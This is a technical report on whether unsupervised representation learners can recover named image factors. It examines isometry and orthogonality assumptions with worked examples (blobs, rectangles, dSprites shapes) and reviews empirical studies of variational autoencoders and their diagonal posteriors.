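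The set of transformations between equivalent descriptions may also fail to be a group. Suppose a learner with a round Gaussian prior allows only two generators, which differ by a rotation of 60 degrees. The set then contains that rotation, its inverse and the identity, but not the 120-degree rotation produced by applying it twice. Most classes of interest don't have this problem, since a reparameterised generator usually also belongs to the class.

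Groups of data with different factor distributions reduce the ambiguity, as in the theorem of Khemakhem and colleagues. Xi and Bloem-Reddy use such groups, or environments, to build strongly identifiable models, which have no ambiguity. One way is to fix the factor distributions of enough environments before or during training and publish them. Another, which applies when there are as many observed dimensions as factors, is to restrict the generator to triangular increasing maps, in which the first output depends only on the first input, the second only on the first two, and so on.

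The uniqueness of the triangular solution is partly a matter of convention. Laboratories that order the observed variables the same way would recover the same coordinates, but a different order would generally give different ones. The solution also comes from the same conditional distribution functions as the Darmois construction, which can mix the true factors. Reproducible coordinates are useful for comparing results, but they are not evidence that anyone has found the factors behind the data.

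### Whether an equivalence class is enough

Many people want a disentangled representation so that they can control one factor at a time. A photo editor wants a slider that changes only the lighting, and a biologist may want to alter the effect of one gene while holding the experimental batch fixed. If a model is determined only up to a rotation, no particular control changes one factor alone. Matthes and colleagues warn that without identifiability, separate training runs may encode incompatible factors, which undermines both interpretation and transfer to new tasks.

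Xi and Bloem-Reddy's own analysis supports part of this objection. A common way to demonstrate disentanglement is to encode an image, add a fixed amount δ to one latent coordinate and generate the new image. They prove that equivalent models agree on the result for every image, coordinate and amount only if the models differ by a shift. Even a harmless change of scale breaks the agreement, because the same δ then changes the image by a different amount. That test is stricter than most users need. A photo editor wants the lighting slider to produce the same series of images in any model, and it still does after each factor is rescaled, but not after a rotation.

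Some scientific uses also need separate coordinates. Xi and Bloem-Reddy describe a method for determining which of two measured variables causes the other. A researcher fits a model with independent factors and tests whether one variable is independent of a particular factor. Applying a separate function to each factor does not change the answer, but rotating the factors can. Syrota and colleagues concede that their approach does not directly apply to many causal questions, because geometry provides no preferred coordinate system for finding independent factors.

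They suggest looking for geometric factors instead, such as the curves along which the data vary most. Each laboratory would then find the same curves, provided the spread differs clearly between directions. This approach fails for positions that fill a square evenly, just as Isomap's principal axes did. Even when one direction has the greatest spread, it need not match a named factor.

A better reply to the objection is that recovering an equivalence class reduces the help a user needs. Suppose a learner has recovered d factors up to a rigid motion. Two images that differ only in lighting then give the direction of the lighting factor, and d − 1 such pairs, each for a different factor, determine all the axes, since the last must be perpendicular to the rest. If the factors are recovered only up to an affine map, d pairs give every direction but not the scales. If all measure-preserving maps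 remain possible, no finite number of pairs is enough. Whoever supplies the pairs also decides which factors get names, and the images alone would have allowed other choices.

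## Whether distances between images pick out the factors people name

Researchers on the geometric side hope to do without a person who supplies chosen pairs of images and names the axes. This works only if the coordinates in which the generator is a local isometry, or at least an orthogonal map, are the ones people would name. Horan and colleagues accept that this can fail. If the true factors behind the cat pictures were the two coordinates that their autoencoder found, instead of fur colour and pose, their method would not recover them. For simple shapes, we can calculate whether the two sets of coordinates match. The calculations in this section are original to this report except where a source is named.

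### Position and brightness

Take a soft-edged white blob on a black background, with horizontal position x and brightness a. Brightening the blob adds more of the same picture. Moving it adds light on one side and removes it on the other, in proportion to a. These two changes are perpendicular, so in units where a blob of brightness 1 has pixel length 1, the metric is

da² + k²a²dx².

The number k is the length of the blob's sideways derivative divided by the length of the blob itself. A dim blob changes the pixels less when it moves, and rescaling x and a separately cannot remove that dependence. Yet the manifold is flat, because this is the metric of polar coordinates with radius a and angle kx. The isometric coordinates are

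s1 = a·cos(kx), s2 = a·sin(kx).

All other isometric coordinates differ from these by a rigid motion, so each of them mixes position with brightness.

For a Gaussian blob of width σ, k = 1/(σ√2), so a shift of about 2.2σ makes kx a quarter turn and changes one coordinate entirely into the other. With σ = 4 pixels, that shift is about 9 pixels.

| Position (pixels) | Brightness | s1 | s2 |
|---|---|---|---|
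| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 8.9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 35.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Dimming the blob lowers the first coordinate at position 0 and the second at position 8.9. The codes repeat after 35.5 pixels, even though blobs that far apart don't overlap. The shortest path along the manifold from the first image to the third dims the blob to 0.71 halfway and then brightens it, because moving a dim blob changes the image less.

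Theorem 1 of Horan and colleagues does not cover this family, because it requires isometric coordinates that are linear mixtures of functions of one factor each, and a·cos(kx) is not such a mixture. Hessian eigenmaps would return s1 and s2 up to a linear map, and no linear ICA step could then separate x from a. The local-isometry score they use to tune their method would be nearly perfect here, so it would not reveal the failure. A learner could still detect the problem if x and a are independent, because the points (s1, s2) then fill part of a ring, and no linear mixture of s1 and s2 has independent coordinates.

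The orthogonality condition does better, since x and a act perpendicularly. But s1 and s2 also act perpendicularly. They are not independent, so a learner that required both orthogonality and independence could reject them.

Horan and colleagues tested their method on a similar family, squares that vary in diagonal position and colour, and it reached an MCC of 0.997. They state that rescaling each factor separately makes this generator a local isometry, which is true only for some ranges of colour. Let r be a colour's distance from black in RGB space and ℓ the length travelled along the range of colours. The metric is then dℓ² + k²r²dx². If all the colours are equally far from black, r is constant and the statement holds. If the colours run straight from red to green, r falls by 29 per cent in the middle, and the manifold is curved. If they run from grey to white, the case is the same as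 the brightness example.

Horan and colleagues describe the factor only as colour, but their MCC score suggests that the colours were probably about equally far from black. A sharp-edged square 10 pixels wide covers 100 pixels, and moving it one pixel sideways changes 20 pixels, so k is about 0.45 per pixel and a quarter turn takes only 3.5 pixels. If the factor had been plain brightness, s1 and s2 would have gone through several full turns as the square crossed the frame, and the MCC would have been close to zero. If the colours were about equally far from black, the result is correct for those images but not for coloured objects in general.

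The problem does not arise in two of the other families on their list, because nothing in them moves. In aligned faces, the colours of the hair, eyes and mouth affect separate, fixed regions. If the mouth also moved, its colour and position would interact as the blob's do.

### Width and height, or area and aspect ratio

Rectangles with a fixed centre have no isometric coordinates, but changes in their width and height are still orthogonal, because the metric Donoho and Grimes found for half-width a and half-height b, diag(b, a), is diagonal.

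A person might equally well describe a rectangle by its area and its aspect ratio. Growing it at a fixed aspect ratio changes (a, b) in the direction (a, b). Making it wider at a fixed area changes it in the direction (a, −b). Under the metric diag(b, a), the dot product of these directions is

b·a² − a·b² = ab(a − b),

and both have squared length ab(a + b). The cosine of the angle between them is

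(a − b)/(a + b),

which is zero for a square, 1/3 for a rectangle twice as wide as it is high, and 3/5 for one four times as wide. These correspond to angles of 90, 71 and 53 degrees.

Orthogonality doesn't single out width and height either. The direction perpendicular to a curve of equal-area rectangles is (1, 1), which adds the same amount to both half-lengths and leaves a − b unchanged. Area and the difference between width and height are therefore another perpendicular pair, and a similar calculation shows that aspect ratio and perimeter are too. A learner that accepts any orthogonal generator can pair area with the difference between width and height, which hardly anyone names as a factor, but it can't pair area with aspect ratio.

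If someone draws width and height independently, the learner has a good reason to prefer them to the other perpendicular pairs. But if a designer draws area and aspect ratio independently, the true generator isn't an orthogonal map, so a learner restricted to orthogonal maps has excluded the correct answer. The pixel-level criteria of Matthes and colleagues wouldn't help the designer either, because width and height move different edges, while area and aspect ratio both move all four.

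### The standard benchmark

Many papers on disentanglement use dSprites, a collection of images of simple shapes. Horan and colleagues describe dSprites and its variants as simple objects that translate and rotate, and cite Donoho and Grimes for the claim that such manifolds satisfy local isometry. Donoho and Grimes proved isometry for symmetric shapes that translate and for shapes that pivot, but not for shapes that do both. The description also omits size. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) lists the factors as size, orientation and two positions, for a square, an ellipse and a heart in 64 by 64 greyscale images.

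The boundary formula of Donoho and Grimes gives the metric for each case. Let a square of side s move and turn about its centre. Translation contributes half the perimeter, 2s, in each direction. When the square turns, a boundary point at distance t from the middle of its edge moves outward or inward at speed t per radian. The integral of t² over the four edges is s³/3. The off-diagonal entries cancel by symmetry, so the metric is

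2s(dx² + dy²) + (s³/3)dθ².

When s is fixed, the coefficients are constant, so the claim holds for a square that moves and turns. A turn of one radian counts as much as a shift of 0.41 times the side.

Even here, the result depends on the range of angles. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, so if the data include every angle, the images form a closed loop as the square rotates, and no continuous function on the manifold can equal the angle. Only x, y and their weighted sums then have zero second derivatives, so Hessian eigenmaps can't recover the angle as a third coordinate.

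Now let the size vary as well. A growing square pushes each edge outward at half the rate at which s grows, which adds s·ds²:

s·[2dx² + 2dy² + ds² + (s²/3)dθ²].

If the side doubles, the same shift covers 1.4 times the distance and the same rotation covers 2.8 times. The generator is orthogonal but not conformal. If rotation is left out, it is conformal after a change in the unit of size, though the manifold is curved.

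An ellipse causes trouble even at a fixed size. Suppose that it is twice as long as it is wide. Moving it crosswise covers 1.7 times as much distance as moving it lengthwise. When its long axis lies along the upward diagonal, moving it right and moving it up change the image in directions 119 degrees apart. The same was true of the tilted bar, which Horan and colleagues can handle because a constant matrix A corrects for a constant tilt. No constant matrix works when the tilt varies. The manifold is also curved. In the plane of the two positions, its curvature is

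(g₁ − g₂)²/(4g₁g₂g₃),

where g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the squared speeds for lengthwise movement, crosswise movement and turning. It is zero only when g₁ = g₂, as for the square. The same formula applies to the heart if it turns about the point that makes turning perpendicular to translation, and a heart generally has unequal g₁ and g₂.

| Images | Generator in the named factors |
|---|---|
| Square moves | Isometry |
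| Square moves and turns | Isometry, after rescaling the angle |
| Square moves and changes size | Conformal, curved manifold |
| Square moves, turns and changes size | Orthogonal only |
| Ellipse moves and turns | In general not orthogonal |

The whole dataset also lacks the required connected support. Koulakis and Seibold model its three shapes as separate manifolds, so a user would have to sort the images by shape before applying Theorem 1.

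Horan and colleagues also cite Donoho and Grimes for faces with different expressions, but that result covers only the vertically blurred cartoon faces.

### The argument from Nash and Kuiper

Horan and colleagues defend their assumption in general terms by citing a theorem of Nash and Kuiper. They write that the theorem allows any manifold to be approximated as closely as one likes by one with an isometric parameterisation, provided that the surrounding space has at least one more dimension than the manifold. This is consistent with the results on curvature, including Gauss's proof that no smooth change of coordinates can flatten a piece of a sphere. The theorem allows surfaces that have tangent planes but lack the well-defined second derivatives that the usual formula for curvature requires.

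Such surfaces work by wrinkling. A zigzag at 60 degrees to a straight path is twice as long as the path, however small its teeth, so it can stay as close to the path as needed. Nash's construction does this for surfaces, using smooth waves instead of teeth, and it can add length in whichever directions need it.

The blob shows how this would make position and brightness isometric. A blob at half brightness moves half as far per pixel of shift as one at full brightness. To make up the difference, add a faint flicker in a part of the frame that the blob never enters:

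(k√(1 − a²)/ω) · (cos(ωx)·p + sin(ωx)·p′),

where p and p′ are two fixed, perpendicular patterns of length 1 and a is less than 1. As x increases, the flicker adds k²(1 − a²)dx² to the metric. The blob itself contributes k²a²dx², and together they give k²dx², which no longer depends on brightness. The flicker also adds a small term in da², which vanishes as ω grows. If the flicker completes a cycle every tenth of a pixel and σ = 4, its length at half brightness is 0.24 per cent of the length of a full-brightness blob, so almost nobody would see it.

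An almost invisible change to the images has therefore made the named factors almost exactly isometric. But the same construction works for any other smooth coordinates, including the completely mixed coordinates of Locatello and colleagues, once they are stretched enough that the generator only shrinks distances. So having an isometric approximation doesn't distinguish the true description from the entangled ones.

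This doesn't contradict the theorem that two isometric generators of the same manifold differ by a rigid motion. The approximations to the true description and to an entangled one trace out different wrinkled surfaces, both very close to the original manifold but not identical to it. The wrinkles also don't affect a learner that works with the original images. For example, Hessian eigenmaps applied to the actual blobs, without the flicker, would return a·cos(kx) and a·sin(kx).

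Horan and colleagues partly recognise the gap. They add that the isometric parameterisation has to match the true factors, up to linear mixing and rescaling, and they use their StyleGAN2 images to check whether it does. Those images can't settle the question, because Horan and colleagues chose the directions for their clear meanings. By contrast, changing one of the network's raw inputs had different meanings in different parts of the latent space, and often had little effect.

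They also report that Hessian eigenmaps found an almost isometric embedding of part of a sphere. How surprising this is depends on the size of that part, because a small cap can be flattened almost isometrically without wrinkles. A flat map that keeps distances from the pole correct stretches the rim by 5 per cent for a cap that reaches 30 degrees from the pole, and by 57 per cent for a hemisphere.

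### Closeness measured on derivatives

Buchholz and Schölkopf give a better reason to think that approximate isometry could be enough. They measure the deviation Θ on the generator's derivatives rather than its images. On this measure, the generator with the flicker isn't close to the original. Its images differ by a fraction of a per cent, but at half brightness their rate of change as the blob moves differs by 87 per cent of k. Buchholz and Schölkopf also think this measure is more realistic, because it's plausible that a generator roughly preserves small distances, but not that it stays close to one particular isometry over its whole range.

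Their first theorem describes what the learner in their MCC bound, which picks the most nearly isometric model that fits the data, has found before it runs linear ICA. If the true factors fill a bounded, connected region with a density between two positive numbers, the learned factors are

As + b + h(s),

where s stands for the true factors, A is a rotation, b is a shift, and the average size of the error h is at most a constant times Θ. The flickering generator is not a candidate because its images are not quite the right ones.

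Linear ICA still has to find the rotation when a small nonlinear part remains. For observations As + η·h(s), Buchholz and Schölkopf prove that there is a solution close to the correct one, with an MCC of at least 1 − Cη² for small η. The bound depends on η² partly because small errors barely lower a correlation. If h is uncorrelated with s and has the same variance, a learned coordinate s + ηh has a correlation with s of 1/√(1 + η²), so an error one tenth the size of the factor still gives a correlation of 0.995. They don't prove that an algorithm will find this solution rather than another, and they note that linear ICA has the same difficulty.

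A simulation with a million samples started fastICA at the correct answer to avoid that problem. The errors shrank with η roughly as predicted, but they were already of order 1 when η was about 0.1 or higher.

The blob shows that the constants matter as much as the exponents. If its brightness varies only between 0.95 and 1.05 and its position varies over a range of 2.2σ, the true generator in the coordinates (a, kx) is within about 5 per cent of an isometry at every point. But s1 and s2 are exactly isometric coordinates, so the learner picks those. In them, the points fill a thin quarter of a ring. After ICA, one learned coordinate follows the position almost perfectly. The other mostly measures how far the blob is from the middle of its range, and its correlation with brightness is only 0.28. The MCC is about 0.64.

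This is consistent with the theorem because the constant depends on the region that the factors fill. Here the region is 0.1 wide and 1.6 long, and a long, thin strip can bend a lot without stretching much, as a steel ruler does. The region has this shape when one factor changes the image much less than another, which is probably common in photographs.

Buchholz and Schölkopf suggest that their results justify the experiments of Horan and colleagues, whose generators are only approximately isometric. The link is qualitative, because nobody has calculated the constant or the deviation for those images. Buchholz and Schölkopf call the images real-world data, although StyleGAN2 generated them. They also show that certain random functions become more isometric as the number of observed dimensions grows. This doesn't help with the blob, because k barely changes when the picture has more pixels,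 and moving a dim blob still changes the image half as much as moving a bright one.

They demonstrate the opposite kind of fragility with a small experiment. They drew two Gaussian factors and trained a piecewise linear network to approximate a rotation whose angle depends on the radius and reaches about 105 degrees. This network served as the true generator. In theory, the factors are still identifiable up to a linear map. They then started a variational autoencoder at the true solution, with the true generator as its decoder and the inverse as its encoder, and trained it on the generated data. The autoencoder left the true solution and settled on a simple rotation or reflection of the data.

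The twisted data look almost exactly like an untwisted Gaussian cloud, so the true solution fits hardly better than a simple one, and the autoencoder's bias towards simple maps that preserve geometry decided the outcome. Supporters of the geometric approach can cite this as evidence that trained models tend towards isometry even when the training objective doesn't require it, while sceptics can reply that here the tendency led the model away from the truth. Both readings are fair, but the experiment is a two-dimensional illustration, so it doesn't show how strong the bias is for images.

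Buchholz and Schölkopf's theorem assumes that the learner knows the image distribution and its manifold exactly. They acknowledge that with a finite set of images, or with noise larger than the flicker, the difficulty raised by Nash's work returns, because wrinkled generators become candidates again. They conclude that a learner would also need a restriction such as a penalty on higher derivatives. Such a penalty is reasonable, but it is another inductive bias that the learner cannot confirm from the images.

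### Pixels, transport or learned features

Every result so far depends on measuring distance pixel by pixel. Hamm and colleagues question that choice with the example of two images of the same car in different parts of the frame. The images are far apart in pixel distance, although a person would say they show the same thing. Transport distance avoids this problem because it is proportional to how far the car has moved.

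The transport distance also separates position from shape. Its square is the squared distance between the two centres of mass plus the squared transport distance between the centred pictures. This solves the position part of the problem with the ellipse that moves and turns, because position forms a flat two-dimensional block, separate from size and orientation. A learner still has to find the horizontal and vertical axes within that block.

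Transport distance separates other named factors less well. Hamm and colleagues first scale every picture to the same total brightness, so their method handles position and brightness by discarding brightness. For rectangles of width a and height b, the transport metric is proportional to da² + db², and the cosine of the angle between changes in area and changes in aspect ratio is (a² − b²)/(a² + b²). For a rectangle twice as wide as it is high, that's 0.6, compared with 0.33 for pixel distance, so the two factors are further from perpendicular under the transport metric.

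Size and orientation run into the blob's problem again. For an ellipse of fixed proportions with half-axes p and q, a standard formula for transport between ellipses gives the metric

dr² + c²r²dθ², with c = (p² − q²)/(p² + q²),

where r is proportional to the size of the ellipse. This is the polar metric again, with size in place of brightness and orientation in place of position. For an ellipse twice as long as it is wide, c = 0.6. The isometric coordinates r·cos(cθ) and r·sin(cθ) mix its size with its orientation.

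One could instead measure distances between the features that a neural network computes from the images. If F is the Jacobian of the feature network, the induced metric becomes JᵀFᵀFJ, and the network can give more weight to changes that matter to people. This may well bring the isometric coordinates closer to the named factors. But with a free choice of features, one can make any coordinates isometric. For example, a feature network that outputs the horizontal and vertical positions of the white square makes those positions isometric coordinates, and a network that outputs the completely mixed coordinates does the same for them. Isometry in feature space is therefore informative only if someone chose the features without reference to the factors. If the network learned its features from labelled photographs, the names came from the labels, and the learner is no longer unsupervised in the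 original sense.

### Measurements on image manifolds

Koulakis and Seibold recently measured the geometry of image manifolds directly. They added transformations to dSprites and COIL-20, a set of photographs of 20 objects, and sampled every combination on a dense grid. They estimated each column of the Jacobian from the difference between neighbouring images, then calculated the metric and curvature from those estimates. They report near-exact accuracy in cases where general-purpose estimators are unreliable.

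Their tools could check every line of the dSprites table above, because the metric's off-diagonal entries show whether the named factors act perpendicularly. The curvature estimate assumes that the images have five continuous derivatives, but images of shapes with sharp edges do not have even one, so the results for them will depend on how they were blurred or drawn on the pixel grid. The method also needs a small number of known factors, so it can test the geometric assumption on a benchmark but not on an arbitrary collection of photographs.

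*Efficient Mean Curvature Computation on High-Dimensional Data Manifolds* (2026) estimates curvature from unlabelled data. It reports average scores of 0.013 for MNIST (handwritten digits) and 0.011 for Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures), compared with 0.036 for a dataset of activity recordings. The paper concludes that the image manifolds are nearly flat at the scale of neighbouring images.

Low mean curvature does not establish local isometry, because mean curvature measures how a surface bends in the surrounding space. A saddle can have zero mean curvature and still have no isometric coordinates, while a rolled sheet of paper has isometric coordinates despite its mean curvature. Any smooth surface is also nearly flat in a small enough patch. Even exact flatness would not be enough to recover the factors, since the blob's manifold is flat everywhere and its isometric coordinates still mix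 them.

Beaudett, Liang and Srivastava (2025), in *Investigating Image Manifolds of 3D Objects*, studied rendered objects such as cars and sofas. They rotated each object or moved a light around it, then looked for points in a low-dimensional space whose straight-line distances match the pixel distances between images. They used eight dimensions even for images that vary only in one angle, and concluded that the manifolds are smooth but clearly nonlinear. This, too, concerns bending in the surrounding space, because a family of images with one factor is always intrinsically flat.

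The full set of rotations is different because no smooth metric on it can be flat everywhere. Beaudett and colleagues note that if an object has no symmetry and its image changes smoothly as it turns, the images of all its orientations form a closed three-dimensional manifold with the same topology as the set of rotations. A closed flat manifold always unrolls into infinite flat space, as a circle unrolls into a line, but the set of rotations unrolls into a three-dimensional sphere. No generator of these images can therefore be a local isometry over the full range of orientations, whether distances come from pixels, transport or learned features. A learner could at most find nearly isometric coordinates for a limited range, such as faces that turn a little to either side.

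## What trained models show

Exact local isometry fails for most families of images, including any asymmetric object seen from every direction. Yet networks trained without labels have separated position, size and colour in benchmark images. Researchers who hold the geometric view take this as support, while sceptics reply that the benchmarks happened to suit the networks.

Most of these networks are variational autoencoders. For each image x, the encoder outputs a mean μ_j and a standard deviation σ_j for every latent coordinate j. The decoder receives a random draw from these Gaussians and produces a reconstruction x̂. Training minimises the average of

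‖x − x̂‖² + β · ½ Σ_j (μ_j² + σ_j² − log σ_j² − 1).

The second term measures how far the Gaussians for one image, called its posterior, are from a standard Gaussian. A β-VAE weights this term more heavily by setting β above 1. The posterior is diagonal, so the noise in one coordinate is uncorrelated with the noise in the others.

### The study of 12,000 models

In 2019 Locatello and colleagues accompanied their impossibility theorem with an experiment comparing six variants of the variational autoencoder. Two limit how much information the code can carry, two penalise dependence between the coordinates, and two push the overall distribution of codes towards one with independent coordinates. They trained each variant on each of seven datasets, at six penalty strengths and with 50 random seeds, for a total of 12,600 models. A seed fixes the initial weights and the random draws during training.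 All models had the same network architecture and ten latent coordinates.

Four of the datasets were existing benchmarks: dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB and Shapes3D. The other three were versions of dSprites with random colours, noisy backgrounds, or backgrounds cut from Munch's *The Scream*. Locatello and colleagues scored every model with six measures of disentanglement, including MIG and DCI.

The choice of variant explained only 37 per cent of the variation in scores, on average. Variant and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the seed accounted for the rest. A run with a good seed and a poor setting often scored higher than one with a bad seed and a good setting.

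This matters because someone with unlabelled photographs has to choose one model, and all six measures need the true factors. Locatello and colleagues tried three ways to choose without them:

- Rules of thumb. No variant was consistently best, and no penalty strength worked well everywhere.
- Scores that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error and the training objective itself. Some of these correlated with disentanglement on some datasets, but no clear pattern emerged.
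- Settings copied from a labelled dataset. The best setting on one dataset beat or matched a randomly chosen model on another 59.3 per cent of the time when the measure stayed the same, and 54.9 per cent when the measure changed too. A coin toss would give about 50 per cent.

Even when the dataset and measure stayed the same, the best setting beat or matched a random model only 80.7 per cent of the time, because the new run had a different seed. Copying settings worked well between dSprites and its coloured version, but their images are nearly the same.

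Stronger penalties generally made random draws from the posteriors less correlated across coordinates, as intended. But they generally made the means μ_j, which people normally use as the representation, more correlated. A higher disentanglement score also did not reliably reduce the number of labelled examples needed to predict the factors from the code.

The journal version extended the study to more than 14,000 models and eight datasets and reached the same conclusions, which apply to the methods of that period. Other researchers have since proposed ways to choose models without labels, and Locatello and colleagues were later able to do this using pairs of images that share factors.

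The study shows that models succeeded unreliably, but it doesn't show that they succeeded by chance. A plain autoencoder, whose training favours no direction in its latent space, scores much lower than a variational one. In a later comparison on Shapes3D, it had a MIG of 0.06, against 0.60 for a β-VAE. Something in the variational autoencoder must therefore favour the named factors on these images.

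### How noise favours perpendicular influences

Variational autoencoders favor particular latent axes because their posterior has a diagonal covariance. The Gaussian prior that the codes have to match doesn't explain this preference. Its coordinates are independent, but it is round, so it looks the same after any rotation. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, proved that if the posterior could have any shape, rotating the latent space and adjusting the decoder to match would leave the training objective unchanged. They assume that people adopted the diagonal posterior for computational convenience, hence the "accident" in the title.

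Their argument starts from the noise. Let J_j be column j of the decoder's Jacobian. For small noise, the random draws add an expected error of

Σ_j σ_j² ‖J_j‖²

to the reconstruction. The model could reduce this error by shrinking every σ_j, but the term −log σ_j² makes precision expensive. Suppose the total spent on precision, −Σ_j log σ_j², is fixed. The error is then smallest when σ_j²‖J_j‖² is the same for every coordinate, so coordinates with a strong effect on the image get less noise. The error that remains depends on the product of the column lengths.

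Rotating the latent space changes the lengths of the columns but not the volume they span. The product of the lengths is at least that volume, and equals it only when the columns are perpendicular. The noise therefore adds least to the loss when the coordinates change the image in perpendicular directions.

In horizontal and vertical coordinates, the metric for the tilted bar from the discussion of Isomap has diagonal entries 5 and 5 and off-diagonal entries −3. If σ1σ2 = 1, the smallest possible noise error is 2√(5 × 5) = 10. In coordinates along the two diagonals, the metric is diag(8, 2) and the smallest error is 2√(8 × 2) = 8. The pressure to reduce noise error therefore favours the diagonals, even if a person would name horizontal and vertical position as the factors.

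For the white square, the metric is a multiple of the identity and every rotation gives the same error, so the noise alone can't determine the axes. The Gaussian prior helps because the model has to stretch evenly spread positions to turn them into a Gaussian cloud. If it stretches the horizontal and vertical positions separately, the latent variables' influences on the image remain perpendicular everywhere. If it then rotates the cloud, as in the complete mixing of Locatello and colleagues, those influences stop being perpendicular away from the centre.

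Rolínek and colleagues proved their main theorem for an idealised problem in which the average reconstructions are fixed and the decoder's Jacobian can rotate separately at each image. In that problem, every local minimum is global, and the Jacobian's columns are perpendicular at every minimum. A real decoder is a single smooth function and can't rotate its Jacobian freely at every image, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will produce perpendicular columns.

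Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, connected this pressure to independent mechanism analysis. They studied decoders that add Gaussian noise of variance 1/γ² to each output, in the limit where γ is large. The latent values that could have produced an image then follow a distribution close to a Gaussian with covariance (JᵀJ)⁻¹/γ². A diagonal posterior can match it only if JᵀJ is diagonal. With the best diagonal choice, the remaining mismatch, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

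Σ_j log ‖J_j‖ − ½ log det(JᵀJ).

Gresele and colleagues had proposed this quantity, c, as a penalty, so in this limit a variational autoencoder maximises the log-likelihood of the data minus c.

The proof assumes that the observations have as many dimensions as there are factors, which isn't true of images, and that the encoder can represent any function. The experiments suggest that the result extends beyond these conditions. Reizinger and colleagues trained an ordinary variational autoencoder on images of simple shapes that varied in horizontal position, vertical position, size and colour. In the best model, the correlations between true and learned factors ranged from 0.93 to 0.996. On synthetic data, recovery worsened when they altered a conformal generator so that the factors' influences on its output were no longer perpendicular.

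They left out shape, which is discrete, and rotation, which causes problems for symmetric objects. They speculate that they succeeded because they chose images whose factors act perpendicularly, and that Locatello and colleagues presumably did not. The metrics calculated for dSprites partly support this. The effects of moving and resizing a square are perpendicular, but the effects are generally not perpendicular when an ellipse rotates.

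### A condition on averages

Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, gives a more exact account of the pressure. For a decoder d with noise variance σ², the best Gaussian posterior for an image x has a covariance Σ that satisfies

Σ⁻¹ = I + (1/βσ²) · E[ JᵀJ − (x − d(z))ᵀH ],

where H contains the decoder's second derivatives and E averages over the posterior. If Σ is diagonal, the average in brackets has to be diagonal as well. But off-diagonal entries can cancel between the two terms, or between different points near the same image. The posterior therefore favours perpendicular influences only on average. With a larger β, the posterior is wider and the average covers a larger neighbourhood of the image.

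Allen also defines disentanglement differently. The factors' influences must be perpendicular, and the strength of each factor's influence must depend on that factor alone. Rescaling each factor then makes the generator a local isometry, so the definition covers only flat manifolds and excludes the disc that moves and changes size.

Allen's definition of disentanglement also doesn't refer to the factors that produced the data. Suppose Gaussian factors z generate data through a linear map with singular value decomposition USVᵀ. If the singular values differ, a linear variational autoencoder with a diagonal posterior learns the decoder US, up to the order and sign of its columns. Its latent coordinates are Vᵀz, a rotation of the original factors. Allen calls this representation disentangled because its coordinates are independent and change the data in perpendicular directions. Under the usual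 definition, it is entangled unless V only reorders the factors.

### Removing the pressure

If the diagonal posterior is responsible, allowing the noise to be correlated should lower the scores. Rolínek and colleagues tested this by giving a β-VAE a posterior with a full covariance matrix. On dSprites, its disentanglement score, a variant of MIG, fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder. The decoder's distance from having perpendicular columns rose from 0.76 to 1.73, compared with 1.86 for a random decoder.

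Simon and colleagues ran a stronger version in 2026. They replaced the diagonal posterior of a β-VAE with a normalising flow, which can represent much more complicated distributions, and kept the architecture and training procedure the same. Training still pushed the codes to match a Gaussian with independent coordinates. If independence were what separates the factors, the more flexible model should do at least as well. The table gives the average and spread over 10 seeds.

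| Dataset | Score | Diagonal posterior | Flow posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | DCI disentanglement | 0.19 ± 0.10 | 0.10 ± 0.03 |
| dSprites | MIG | 0.11 ± 0.07 | 0.04 ± 0.02 |
| 3DShapes | DCI disentanglement | 0.53 ± 0.30 | 0.18 ± 0.04 |
| 3DShapes | MIG | 0.23 ± 0.18 | 0.06 ± 0.02 |

3DShapes is another name for Shapes3D. If the spreads are standard deviations, the fall in the average DCI score is about three times its standard error on each dataset, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Individual runs still overlap. On dSprites, for example, a β-VAE one standard deviation below the β-VAE average scores about the same as the average flow model.

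The result fits the geometric explanation well, since without the diagonal restriction nothing in the model favors one rotation over another. It also helps explain why the choice of variant made so little difference in the 2019 study. All six variants had diagonal posteriors, so Locatello and colleagues never varied the part of the model that matters in the geometric explanation.

Simon and colleagues also compared models on synthetic data with six independent factors. Flows without an orthogonality penalty had an MCC of 0.71, variational autoencoders 0.82, and flows with the penalty 0.96. The autoencoders' indirect pressure toward orthogonality therefore helped, but less than the explicit penalty.

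These experiments show that orthogonality helps on data where the named factors act in roughly perpendicular directions, but not how common such data are. Simon and colleagues themselves say that variational autoencoders do well mainly on synthetic images with well-separated factors.

### Changing the images but not the factors

In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) tested the other half of the explanation. They accept the mechanism, which they had described in 2018. They claim that it finds the directions in which the images locally vary most, and that in the standard benchmarks these happen to be the named factors.

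To test this, they changed the images slightly but kept the same independent factors behind them. They trained several β-VAEs on the same data and kept the most disentangled and the most entangled, as measured by MIG. Then they trained a network to add a faint pattern to each image, chosen to make the entangled model's codes better for reconstructing the images and the disentangled model's codes worse. No pixel changed by more than 0.1 on dSprites or 0.175 on Shapes3D.

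They trained new models on the altered images and, as a control, on images with random noise of the same size. The table shows the average MIG over 10 seeds.

| Model | dSprites | Altered | Noise | Shapes3D | Altered | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
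| SlowVAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

On Shapes3D, the alterations sharply lowered the scores of all four variational models, while noise of the same size did not lower them. The dSprites results are less clear, because noise also lowered most of the scores and lowered FactorVAE's more than the alterations did. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that the noise hid factors with a small effect on the image, such as orientation. Retuning the models on the altered images recovered some of the drop in scores, but only at penalties so strong that the models stopped using some of their coordinates.

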